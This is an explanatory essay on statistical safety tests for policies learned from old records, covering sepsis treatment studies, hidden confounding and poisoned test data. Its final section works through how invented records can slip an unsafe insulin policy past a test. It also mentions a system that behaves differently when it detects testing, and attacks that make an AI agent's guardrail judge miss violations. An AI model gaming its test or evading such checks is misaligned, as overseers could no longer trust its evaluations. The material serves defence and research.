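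In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, examined how far to trust evaluations of such policies. They learned a similar policy from 80% of 19,275 patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero, meaning that their doctors had done what the policy recommended at every step. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

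The 25 matched patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Much of this difference arises because longer stays include more decisions on which doctors can disagree with the policy. If doctors agree with a policy 80% of the time, they agree throughout 41% of stays with four decisions but only 5.5% of stays with thirteen.

With one weighted estimator, a policy of never treating anyone seemed to outperform the others, including the doctors. Only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors counted towards its score, and they were less ill to begin with. The unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. An estimate based on a learned model of the patients was much more stable, but so optimistic that it implied no deaths. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment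 for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data contained evidence against treating them and almost none about leaving them untreated.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed the same oddity in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs beat the doctors in most of 500 runs. They objected that a patient's death always counts against the doctors, but hardly counts against the program when it would have chosen a different treatment. A policy can therefore improve its score by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases.

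Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that this explains the AI Clinician's score, since the program recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They had also restricted the program to fairly common treatments, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended one. They acknowledged that their bootstrap confidence interval may be biased and stressed that the system was not ready for clinical use.

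The reply deals well with the suspicion that the program had simply learned to withhold drugs, but it doesn't resolve the coverage problem. A sequence of treatments can be very rare even if each treatment in it is common. Doctors made about 14 decisions for each patient in these records. Even if they had agreed with the program half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received the recommended treatment every time.

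The problem persists in recent work. Sun and Tang (2025) varied the time between decisions in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, using a test set of about 2,750 intensive-care stays. The table shows their results for policies trained and tested at the same interval. The survival rate under the doctors' treatment was 94.1%.

| Time between decisions | Effective sample size | Estimated survival |
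|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8% |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2% |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9% |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1% |

The estimated benefit is largest where the fewest records support it, and all four 95% confidence intervals include the doctors' rate. These sample sizes are also somewhat inflated, because Sun and Tang clipped the weights and mixed a little of the doctors' behaviour into each policy before evaluating it.

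Policies that stay closer to existing practice are easier to evaluate. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a system for treating low blood pressure that gives advice only where doctors had used several different treatments for similar patients. Its effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with about 1,000 for current practice. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) similarly conclude that historical records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

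### Limits that apply to every method

If an action is absent from the data, collecting more data under the same rule doesn't help. The log would look the same whether the untried dose always causes harm or never does, just as test data would look the same whether or not a sudden change came after the test.

Generalising from recorded situations to unrecorded ones can require an enormous amount of data, even when conditions seem ideal. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies a case in which d known features describe each situation and action, the expected future reward under any policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features, and the data vary as evenly as possible across them. Ordinary regression works well when there is one decision, but when there are H decisions, for every method there is some environment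 in which it needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value even roughly. For ten features, that is about 10 million records for ten decisions and 95 trillion for twenty. So many are needed because small errors about late decisions can grow at each step back towards the first.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related limit for data that do have coverage. A bounded ratio between how often a situation arises under a policy and how often it appears in the data is not enough for efficient learning, even if the model can represent the correct values. The result holds even with three decisions.

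Both results concern worst cases, and a real clinic may be much easier. A guarantee must still hold in the worst case unless it states an assumption that rules that case out. Wang and colleagues say it would help to assume either that the data are close to what the candidate policy would produce or that the model satisfies much stronger conditions.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

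Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, restrict the new policy itself. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each situation in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old policy. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to whichever action looks best among those that meet the threshold.

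Suppose that in some situation the old rule gave a low dose on 100 days, a medium dose on 90 and a high dose on 10, matching its probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. With a threshold of 20 days, SPIBB keeps the high dose at 5% and moves the other 95% to the better of the low and medium doses. It keeps the high dose even if those ten days went badly, because ten days are too few to judge by. A variant can use rare actions less often than the old rule did, but not more often. It has no proof of safety, though it was usually safer than SPIBB in the experiments.

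Laroche and colleagues ran each method 100,000 times and averaged the worst 1% of runs. In a small grid world, ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared in the data only once or twice. SPIBB's worst runs mostly did at least as well as the old policy, but SPIBB improved more slowly when the old policy was bad and data were scarce.

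The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With probability 1 − δ, it limits how much worse the new policy can be than the old one, and the limit shrinks as the threshold rises. For the grid world, with a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of more than 100, where the best policy scores 0.6. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) confirms that researchers usually set the threshold by hand because the theory requires too many samples. It reduces the number required by pooling records from situations that share a known mechanism, such as the failure rate of the same component. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated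 Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows that the method also works when the old policy is unknown and has to be estimated from the log.

Like SPIN, the forecasting method described earlier, SPIBB compares the new policy only with the old one and sets no upper limit on harm. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add an absolute requirement. They compute an interval for the probability of each transition, which is wide where there are few data. They then forbid actions whose worst-case probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state is too low. In most of their experiments, this prevented unsafe policies and improved performance. The method requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. It also applies the limit separately from each state, without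 counting risks already taken, so it does not cap the total risk from the start.

### Pessimism and worst-case ranges

Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value of an action, which steers the search towards well-documented behaviour. Results depend heavily on the size of the penalty. In the grid world, one such method worked very well on average with a penalty setting of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it was so conservative that it stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Even at the best setting, it had some catastrophic runs on small datasets. When coverage is poor, Steier advises against deploying a policy until more data are available.

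A company that still wants a figure can report a range. In the first example, the log supports an estimate of 1.9% from the doses that the old rule gave. The candidate would use the untried dose on the other 6% of days, which could all be safe or all harmful, so the true rate of harm lies between 1.9% and 7.9%, before any allowance for sampling error. Counting harms gave the lower figure, and counting safe days gave the upper one. The company can compute the 6% from its own policy, without any assumption about the untried dose. To pass the test on the upper end of the range, the candidate could use that dose on at most about 3% of days, even with unlimited data.

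The company can handle the rare dose the same way, by discarding the few days with a weight of 60 and treating the dose as untried. This cuts Hoeffding's margin from 164 points to 2.6. The company must choose which doses to discard by their logged probabilities, before looking at the outcomes, or the selection will bias the result.

For longer records, the range quickly becomes too wide to be useful. With a 6% chance of an untried dose each day, 35% of weeks contain at least one, and the analysis must assume the worst case for each of those weeks. The company would probably do better to remove the very high dose from the candidate, or to try it on a few patients under close supervision.

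## When an unrecorded factor drives both actions and outcomes

Doctors often choose a dose partly based on things they don't write down, such as how frail a patient looks. If frailty also changes how the patient responds, it is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome. A safety test on old records assumes there are no hidden confounders, meaning that among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of dose was unrelated to how each patient would respond to it.

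Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call this assumption sequential ignorability. They write that researchers often leave it unstated, and that it almost always fails when nobody knows the rule behind the recorded decisions. In their main example, sepsis, emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, and an undiagnosed heart condition can both delay antibiotics and complicate the illness.

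Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the insulin patients are frail but nobody recorded frailty. The high dose causes harm on 14% of days for frail patients and 2% for robust ones, so a policy of always giving it has a true harm rate of 8%. Doctors could see who was frail, and they gave the high dose to 90% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones.

High-dose days with robust patients make up 45% of the log, and those with frail patients make up 5%. The harm rate on high-dose days is therefore (45 × 2% + 5 × 14%)/50 = 3.2%. Doctors gave the high dose on half of all days, so each high-dose day gets a weight of 2, and the weighted estimate is also 3.2%. The average weight is exactly 1, as it should be. A model that predicts harm from the recorded facts would also give 3.2%, so a doubly robust estimate doesn't help.

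As with the wrong logs, more data narrow the margin without correcting the error. With 60,000 days, the Hoeffding margin is again 1 percentage point, so the upper bound is about 4.2% and the policy passes almost every time. The margin measures how far the estimate may be from the average an unlimited log would give, which here is 3.2%.

A hidden confounder can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is. If the doctors had given the high dose to 90% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones, the estimate would have been 12.8%.

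### Limiting the hidden factor's influence

With no limit on hidden confounding, the true rate of harm could be anywhere from 1.6% to 51.6%, because doctors gave another dose on half of the days, and the high dose might have harmed all of those patients or none of them. Statisticians narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the doctors.

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006, states the limit in terms of odds. The odds of an action with probability p are p/(1 − p). Write b(a | s) for the probability of the action given the recorded facts, and b(a | s, u) for its probability given the hidden factor u as well. The model assumes that

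1/Λ ≤ [odds of b(a | s, u)] / [odds of b(a | s)] ≤ Λ.

The *sensitivity parameter* Λ is the largest factor by which the hidden confounder could have changed the odds of an action. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds are 1 given only the recorded facts, but 9 for robust patients and 1/9 for frail ones, so the true Λ is 9.

The correct weight for a day is c(a | s)/b(a | s, u), which the company can't compute. But the model implies that it lies between

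c × [1 + (1/Λ)(1/b − 1)] and c × [1 + Λ(1/b − 1)],

where b and c are the probabilities given the recorded facts. For a candidate that always gives the high dose, with b = 0.5, the range is from 1 + 1/Λ to 1 + Λ. The worst case gives harmful days the largest weight and safe days the smallest.

If the company divides by the average weight, as weighted importance sampling does, the worst-case harm rate is 3.2Λ/(3.2Λ + 96.8). This calculation allows some impossible combinations of weights. At Λ = 1.6, it gives high-dose days an average weight of 1.66, but the correct weights must average 2 because doctors gave the high dose half the time. Requiring an average of 2 lowers the worst case to 1.6% × (1 + Λ) for the values of Λ considered here. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) develops tighter bounds of this kind for general data.

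| Λ | Probability of the high dose, given the hidden factor | Worst case, self-normalised weights | Worst case, known average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 11.7% | 8.0% |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | 22.9% | 16.0% |

The worst-case harm rate crosses the 5% ceiling at a Λ of about 1.6 with self-normalised weights and about 2.1 with the known average, both far below the true value of 9. At Λ = 9, the tighter bound is twice the true harm rate, because in the worst case the hidden factor predicts exactly who will be harmed, while frailty predicts it only roughly.

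These figures ignore sampling error. With 60,000 days, adding Hoeffding's margin to the tighter bound lowers the crossing point from 2.1 to about 1.4. The company could then claim, with 95% confidence, that harm stays below 5% if Λ is at most about 1.4. In this example Λ is larger than that, so the claim, though true, doesn't guarantee that harm stays below 5%.

### Choosing a value for Λ

Λ can't be estimated from the log, which would look the same if the doctors had ignored frailty and every patient had a 3.2% risk. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions. The second column of the table expresses Λ in terms a doctor can judge. A Λ of 2 means that no unrecorded sign ever moved the chance of a high dose from 50% to above 67%. If a doctor says "I almost never give that dose to someone who looks frail", a Λ of 2 is too small.

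It is often easier to find the amount of confounding at which the bound crosses a landmark, such as a safety threshold, than to choose Λ in advance. Namkoong and colleagues report this amount, called the *design sensitivity*. The company would then publish 2.1, or 1.4 after accounting for sampling error, and readers would still have to judge whether hidden factors might be stronger than that.

Another common approach is to compare the hidden factor with recorded ones. If leaving age out of the model changes the odds of a high dose by a factor of up to 2.5, a hidden factor as influential as age would be enough to overturn the result. This comparison is more useful for showing that a result is fragile than for showing that it is robust, because the hospital may not have recorded the most influential factors.

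A single Λ for everyone can also be unrealistic. If doctors would never give the high dose to the few patients with an unrecorded condition, those patients' odds of receiving it are zero and no finite Λ is large enough. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) lets the strength of confounding vary between people and allows true treatment probabilities of 0 or 1 for some of them. Insulin doses also vary continuously, rather than being only "high" or "low". *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) derives bounds for continuous treatments and outcomes, but the user must still supply constants that limit the confounding.

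Other recent work, including *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), uses the model to choose a policy as well as to test one. The first paper says that policymakers select Λ from their prior beliefs about the confounding. Better statistics can tighten the bounds for a given Λ, but they don't make a small Λ more plausible.

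### Many decisions in a row

Hidden confounding gets worse when a record contains several decisions. Suppose the candidate gives the high dose twice, the doctors chose each dose separately, and the risks are still 14% for frail patients and 2% for robust ones. Robust patients received two high doses with probability 0.81 and frail patients with probability 0.01, so robust patients outnumber frail ones 81 to 1 in the matching records. The estimate falls from 3.2% to 2.1%, while the true rate is still 8%.

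Namkoong and colleagues show that even weak confounding can make a policy's estimated success rate far too high. In their example, half of the cases end well and half end badly, regardless of the actions taken. The decision-maker takes a certain action 59% of the time in the cases that will end well and 41% of the time in the others. A policy that always takes that action has an estimated success rate of 59% after one decision and 97% after ten. The true rate is 50%, and even unlimited data would not correct the estimate.

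Worst-case bounds have the same problem. With b = 0.5 and Λ = 1.5, the correct weight for one decision can be 1.25 times the computed one. Over a week of 21 doses, the factor can reach 1.25²¹, or about 108, so the bound would be useless for any realistic harm rate.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden factor affects only one decision, and that the analyst knows which. This can be realistic when an expert makes a first judgement and staff then follow a protocol. Their limit on confounding, Γ, follows an older model by Rosenbaum and compares the odds under any two values of the hidden factor, whereas Λ compares one value with the average. A given value of Γ therefore allows less confounding than the same value of Λ. In the insulin example, Λ is 9 and Γ is 81.

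They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, with up to five decisions each. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, which was also the only confounded decision. When the true Γ was 2, standard methods exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. When the true Γ was 5, the hidden factor moved the chance of antibiotics between 31% and 69%. The new bounds still showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a simple bound that multiplies or divides each weight by Γ showed this only up to 1.75.

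In a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, the standard method incorrectly rated a worse treatment plan as better. The new bound showed that a Γ of 2 could explain the plan's apparent advantage. When the researchers changed the simulation so that the plan really was better, the bound confirmed its advantage up to a Γ of 4.2.

These experiments show that a careful worst-case calculation can be informative when a crude one is not. But the simulator ensured that only one decision was confounded, and the margin between 5.6 and 5 is known only because the researchers set the true value. The proof covers only convergence as the data grow, so the method lacks a finite-sample guarantee like Hoeffding's. The one-decision assumption also fails in the running example, because frailty would influence every insulin dose.

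### Hidden factors that last

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) allows confounding at every step of an endless process. Its method bounds the candidate policy's long-run average reward using the ratio of how often the candidate would visit each recorded situation to how often the old policy does. With hidden confounding, the data restrict these ratios but don't determine them. The method therefore searches the ratios consistent with the data and Λ for those that give the lowest and highest average reward.

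To avoid bounds that widen exponentially, Kallus and Zhou assume "memoryless" confounding, in which the ratio does not depend on the hidden factor. This holds if the factor is drawn afresh at each step, like a night of bad sleep unrelated to earlier nights or doses. A fixed trait that affects both treatment and response will usually break the condition, because changing the policy then shifts people with the trait differently from people without it. Kallus and Zhou nevertheless write that the condition holds for fixed traits such as socio-economic status.

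In a two-state example where the hidden factor changed the odds of an action by a factor of 3, the bounds at Λ = 3 contained the true value in every variant tested. In a small grid world with hidden wind, the bounds converged as the data grew, though a larger Λ tended to increase the error in small samples. Computing the bounds is a hard optimisation problem, and the practical algorithm finds only an approximate answer. If it misses the true worst case, the range will be too narrow, and a safety test that relies on it could approve an unsafe policy. Kallus and Zhou recommend using such analyses to decide whether to collect more data or run a randomised trial, not to replace either.

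Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, also assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, and computes bounds for a limited number of steps. The method works backwards from the last decision and, at each step, picks the worst transition probabilities that fit the data and Λ. To include expert knowledge about outcomes, which Λ alone cannot express, the user can also set a second limit, Δ, on how far the hidden factor changes the odds of each next situation.

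In a grid world, a version without the second limit could guarantee that the new policy was better than the old one only for Λ below 3. With Δ = 2, the guarantee held at every Λ tested, up to 10. Bruns-Smith also compared these bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues. In that comparison, only the first decision was confounded, and each method was given the true amount of confounding. Higher values are better.

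| Test environment | Old policy | New policy, no confounding | Lower bound, Namkoong and colleagues | Lower bound, Bruns-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Mountain car | −18.2 | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| Grid world | −0.50 | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

A lower bound on the new policy's value shows an improvement only if it is above the old policy's value. Bruns-Smith's bound is above it in three of the four environments, and the bound from Namkoong and colleagues is above it in one. Bruns-Smith's bound is tighter mostly because it assumes that hidden factors don't persist, while the method of Namkoong and colleagues allows for factors that do. Bruns-Smith says this assumption is unreasonable for many medical applications, where unrecorded traits such as chronic illness persist between visits. The tighter bound would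 not be valid for an insulin patient with unrecorded frailty, for example.

Even with fresh hidden factors, the bounds widened as the number of steps grew to 200, and they widened most at Λ = 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related method that, at each step of the calculation, subtracts a penalty for the worst-case effect of hidden confounding.

### Instruments, proxies and mediators

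Extra data can sometimes replace the assumption about Λ, though each kind of data needs an assumption of its own.

An *instrument* is something that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is unrelated to the hidden factor. Suppose a lottery gave some clinics a screen that suggests the high dose, and doctors there gave that dose to all robust patients and 90% of frail ones. The company doesn't know who was frail, but it sees that 95% of patient-days had a high dose and that 7.3% had both a high dose and harm. Under the high dose, the other 5% of patient-days could all have been safe or all harmful, so the candidate's harm rate is between 7.3% and 12.3%, apart from sampling error, and the policy clearly fails.

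The argument fails if the screen also led nurses to check blood sugar more often, since the screen would then affect harm in a second way. The lottery doesn't rule this out. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses instruments to evaluate policies from confounded records.

Instruments can also help choose Λ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* does this for a job training study in which a lottery decided eligibility. It calculates how far the assumption of no confounding must be relaxed before the resulting bounds are wider than those from the lottery. In the insulin example, the worst case reaches 7.3% only at a Λ of about 3.6, so the lottery would rule out any smaller value.

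*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines both kinds of information in a single bound. In the paper's numerical experiments, adding an instrument narrowed the confidence sets. Analysts can also test the two assumptions jointly against the data, and a contradiction would show that at least one is false.

A *proxy* is a recorded sign of the hidden factor. Suppose a walking test correctly classifies 80% of frail patients and 80% of robust ones. If the company treats the test result as frailty and reweights within each group, the estimate rises only from 3.2% to 4.0%, because the test puts one patient in five in the wrong group. If the company knows the test's error rates, it can solve for the true number of frail patients with each combination of dose and outcome, which gives the correct 8%.

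That calculation requires the test's errors to be unrelated to the dose and the outcome once frailty is taken into account. It also requires the test to be informative about frailty, because the equations have no unique solution if the test is right only half the time. When the error rates are unknown, some methods use a second proxy. For sequences of decisions, earlier and later situations can serve as the proxies, but Kallus and Zhou note that the methods in effect need a proxy for every hidden confounder.

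A *mediator* is a recorded step through which the action has its effect. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies a ride-hailing company that recommends discount programmes to customers. Staff intervene during storms and concerts, and the data don't record these events, so the recommendations are confounded. But a recommendation affects customers only through the final discount, which is recorded and is therefore a mediator.

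For one decision, write m for the mediator and a′ for the actions in the log. The expected outcome of taking action a in situation s is then

Σₘ P(m | a, s) × Σₐ′ P(a′ | s) × E[outcome | m, a′, s].

The first factor describes how the action changes the mediator. The rest describes how the mediator changes the outcome, averaged over the actions that decision-makers actually took. This average removes the hidden factor's influence if three conditions hold:

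- The action has no effect on the outcome except through the mediator.
- No hidden factor influences both the action and the mediator.
- No hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome, once the situation and the action are known.

Shi and colleagues extend the formula to long sequences, assuming memoryless confounding, and derive confidence intervals that are valid in large samples. In simulations, their method's error shrank towards zero as the data grew, while that of a standard doubly robust method did not.

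For insulin, the action could be the prescribed dose, and the mediator could be the amount injected. If frail patients skip injections more often, frailty affects the mediator directly and the method fails. Whether the conditions hold depends on how treatment works in practice, so a clinic can at least discuss them concretely, which is harder with a number like Λ.

### When the log holds the true probabilities

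An unrecorded factor does not bias the estimate if the log contains the actual probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. Suppose software had set the insulin doses, giving the high dose with probability 0.9 to robust patients and 0.1 to frail ones, and had logged that probability but not the frailty. High-dose days then get a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 for robust patients and 1/0.1 = 10 for frail ones. Harmful high-dose days make up 0.9% of the log for robust patients and 0.7% for frail ones, so the estimate is 0.9% × 1.11 + 0.7% × 10 = 8%, which is correct.

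In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues prove this for sequences of decisions. The probabilities of the patient's reactions cancel out of the weight as before, even if they depend on an unrecorded factor. The proof also covers candidate policies that use less information than the old policy did. One example is a lender whose old system used race or gender, which the new system is not allowed to use.

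Their method, UnO, estimates the whole distribution of outcomes. For any value v, it estimates the probability of an outcome at or below v as

(1/n) × (sum of the weights of all records with an outcome ≤ v).

This estimate is unbiased. UnO computes a confidence interval at several values of v and divides the failure allowance among them. Because the true curve never falls as v rises, these intervals also bound it between those values. The smallest and largest mean, variance and percentiles among all curves within these limits give bounds that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The insulin company could, for example, bound the average blood sugar on the worst 5% of days as well as the harm rate.

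The guarantee holds for finite samples. In simulations that included diabetes treatment and a partly observed grid world, UnO's mean bounds were competitive with those of a specialised method, and its variance bounds often needed about a tenth of the data.

The result still requires coverage, but within each hidden group. If the software had never given frail patients the high dose, the log would contain no evidence about that combination. Weights can also be larger than those computed from the recorded facts alone. Here the maximum is 10 instead of 2, so the Hoeffding margin is five times as wide.

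The logged probability must also be conditioned on everything the old policy used to choose the action. If the company has to estimate that probability from records that omit frailty, it gets 0.5 for everyone, and its final estimate is again 3.2%. Chandak and colleagues confirm that the estimate can be wrong in this case even with unlimited data.

This exception helps with logs from automated systems but not with decisions that doctors made themselves. A company that controls the dosing software can create a suitable log for its next test by randomising between doses that doctors consider acceptable and recording the probabilities. If staff override some doses because a patient looks frail, there is a hidden confounder again, unless the company analyses the proposed doses instead of the ones patients received.

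## When someone tampers with the data or adapts to the test

Nobody was trying to defeat the guarantee in any of the failures described so far. An *adaptive adversary*, someone who chooses what to do after learning how the system or its test works, can plant false records before the test or search for the system's weak points after it. A system can also undermine its own test by behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested.

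### False records in the safety data

Ozisik and Thomas asked how many false records it takes to get an unsafe policy through a safety test. Their attacker knows everything the test uses, including the old and candidate policies, the data, the statistical method and the allowed probability of failure. The attacker adds k false records so that a candidate worse than the old policy will pass. Real errors are rarely this harmful, but a test that withstands the worst k records also withstands k accidental ones, such as those caused by a misread note or a wrong drug name.

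In their setting, each record has a reward between 0 and 1, and the candidate passes if the lower bound on its average reward is at least the old policy's average. The bound rises with both the weight and the reward of any record, so the false record that raises it most has the largest possible weight and a reward of 1. To reach that weight, the record repeats at every step the situation and action for which the candidate's probability is highest relative to the old policy's.

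Suppose the insulin company tests its candidate on 2,000 patient-weeks of 21 doses each and allows harm in at most 5% of weeks. The candidate's true harm rate is 8%. It differs from the old rule only after unusually large meals, when it gives the higher dose 80% of the time instead of 50%. Such meals are rare, so most weeks have weights close to 1, and the weights add up to about 2,000. An employee who wants the candidate released inserts one invented week in which every meal was unusually large, every dose was the higher one and no harm occurred. Each dose multiplies the week's weight by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so the total weight is 1.6²¹, or about 19,300. Weighted importance sampling then divides the 160 weighted harmful weeks by the new total of 21,300, which gives an estimated harm rate of 0.75%. Adding a margin of 2.7 points raises this to 3.45%, so the candidate still passes.

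Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of records instead, so in a test that counts harms, adding one fake safe week barely changes the estimate. To change it much, an attacker would have to delete harmful weeks or relabel them as safe. In a test that adds up rewards, as Ozisik and Thomas's does, the fake week adds its full weighted reward to the total.

### α-security

Ozisik and Thomas measure a test's resistance with *α-security*. (This α has nothing to do with the risk tolerance in conformal methods.) A test is α-secure against k false records if it keeps its failure allowance, whatever those records are, once the company raises the required performance by α. A smaller α means a more robust test. For ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's inequality, k false records among n real ones can raise the lower bound by at most

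W × [ √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)) + k/(n + k) ],

where W is the largest possible weight. The square roots show how extra records shrink the margin, and the last term is the share of false records. With 1,500 real records, one false record and a W of 19,300, the bound can rise by 13, although true performance never exceeds 1.

A test based on weighted importance sampling has no valid failure allowance to protect, so Ozisik and Thomas define *quasi-α-security* for such tests. It requires only that, after the increase of α, tampering does not make an unsafe policy more likely to pass than with clean data.

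Ozisik and Thomas tried the attack in a small grid world and a diabetes simulator, with 1,500 real records and 750 trials for each setting. In both, a single false record made a test based on weighted importance sampling pass the worse policy. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49 false records, or about 3.2% of the enlarged data set. They compare this to a morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump. The probability of passing jumped from about 0% to about 100% once the average bound crossed the required level.

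The figure of 49 makes ordinary importance sampling look more secure than it is. Its margin with 1,500 records is about 3.2% of W, so even a perfect policy will normally fail if W is above 32, and in both simulations W was far larger. The false records reverse the test's result when their share of the data, k/(n + k), exceeds the margin as a fraction of W, which is √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))). With δ at 0.05, this first happens at k = 49, whatever the task. Adding 48 false records didn't change the result only because the test would have rejected almost any policy. Ozisik and Thomas also warn against concluding from their result that the ordinary method is better. Weighted importance sampling gives more accurate estimates, so a smaller change is enough to reverse its result.

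### Panacea

Their defence, an algorithm called Panacea, clips the weights. The user chooses α and supplies an upper limit on the number of false records. Panacea then sets the highest cap at which that many false records cannot raise the bound by more than α. For ordinary importance sampling, the cap is α divided by the expression in square brackets above. With 1,500 real records, 49 false ones and an α of 0.1, it is about 3.1. (Since the test adds up rewards, the bias from clipping is on the safe side.)

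The attacker gains nothing from knowing about the cap, because the best false record is still one with the largest weight and a perfect reward. In the insulin example, a cap of 10 would reduce the invented week's weight from 19,300 to 10. The estimated harm rate would then be just under 8%, and the policy would fail.

In the experiments, Panacea with ordinary importance sampling and an α of 0.1 never passed the unsafe policy, even with about 150 false records. With an α of 0.5, it passed the policy after 59 false records in the diabetes simulator and 68 in the grid world. With an α of 5, the cap was so high that these numbers fell back to 49 and 50. With weighted importance sampling and an α of 0.01, the diabetes test withstood 64 false records instead of none, and the grid-world test never passed the unsafe policy.

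To keep the original guarantee, the company must also raise its requirement by α. The old policy in the diabetes simulator scored about 0.22, so with an α of 0.1, a candidate's lower bound would have to reach 0.32, which is a large improvement. A smaller α reduces the required improvement but also lowers the cap, which makes good candidates more likely to fail.

The guarantee also depends on the limit for k. In the experiments, Panacea received the exact number of false records, which nobody would know in practice. If the company allows for 10 when there are 49, the cap is about 15 instead of 3.1, and the bound can rise by 0.48 instead of 0.1. Ozisik and Thomas suggest estimating k from the known error rates of data-processing systems. This seems reasonable for transcription errors, but deliberate attacks have no known error rate. One reviewer of their paper doubted how realistic such a limit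 is and expected it to vary widely between fields. Another pointed out that the paper doesn't show how much worse the worst case is than ordinary data problems, which matters to a clinic deciding whether the protection is worth the good policies it will lose.

Removing suspicious records by hand isn't a reliable alternative. The invented week looks odd, but so do real rare events, which matter most in a safety test. Panacea also leaves the data used to find the candidate unprotected. Tampering with that data makes unsafe candidates more common, which raises the share of releases that are unsafe.

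### An average says little about the worst case

A safety test on randomly drawn cases puts an upper bound on the average rate of harm, but an adversary who acts after the release doesn't draw cases at random. Suppose the insulin policy accepts meal entries from a phone, and one combination of entries and readings makes it give a dangerous dose. By chance, the combination occurs on one day in 100,000, so a test on 2,000 days has a 2% chance of including it, and it adds only 0.001 percentage points to the average harm rate. Someone with access to the phone can produce it every day. The policy and the patient's response to insulin haven't changed, but the adversary now controls the distribution of inputs. If they produce the combination every day, such days are 100,000 times as frequent as in the test distribution, which gives them an importance weight of 100,000.

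Random guessing can be enough if the attacker may try often. If a system passes 1,500 random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.2% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.2%, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%.

Even at a tenth of that rate, it is 18%. A real attacker learns from each failed attempt, so the attempts are not independent and the success rate can rise quickly.

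*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies attacks on guardrails that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as a payment, and block it if a judging model rates it as a violation. Conformal calibration on ordinary violations can certify that the probability of an unsafe episode stays below δ. If an attacker can alter the judge's input, and this raises the judge's miss rate by at most η at any step, the limit after H steps becomes δ + Hη. For example, if δ is 5% and η is 2 percentage points, the limit rises to 25% after ten steps.

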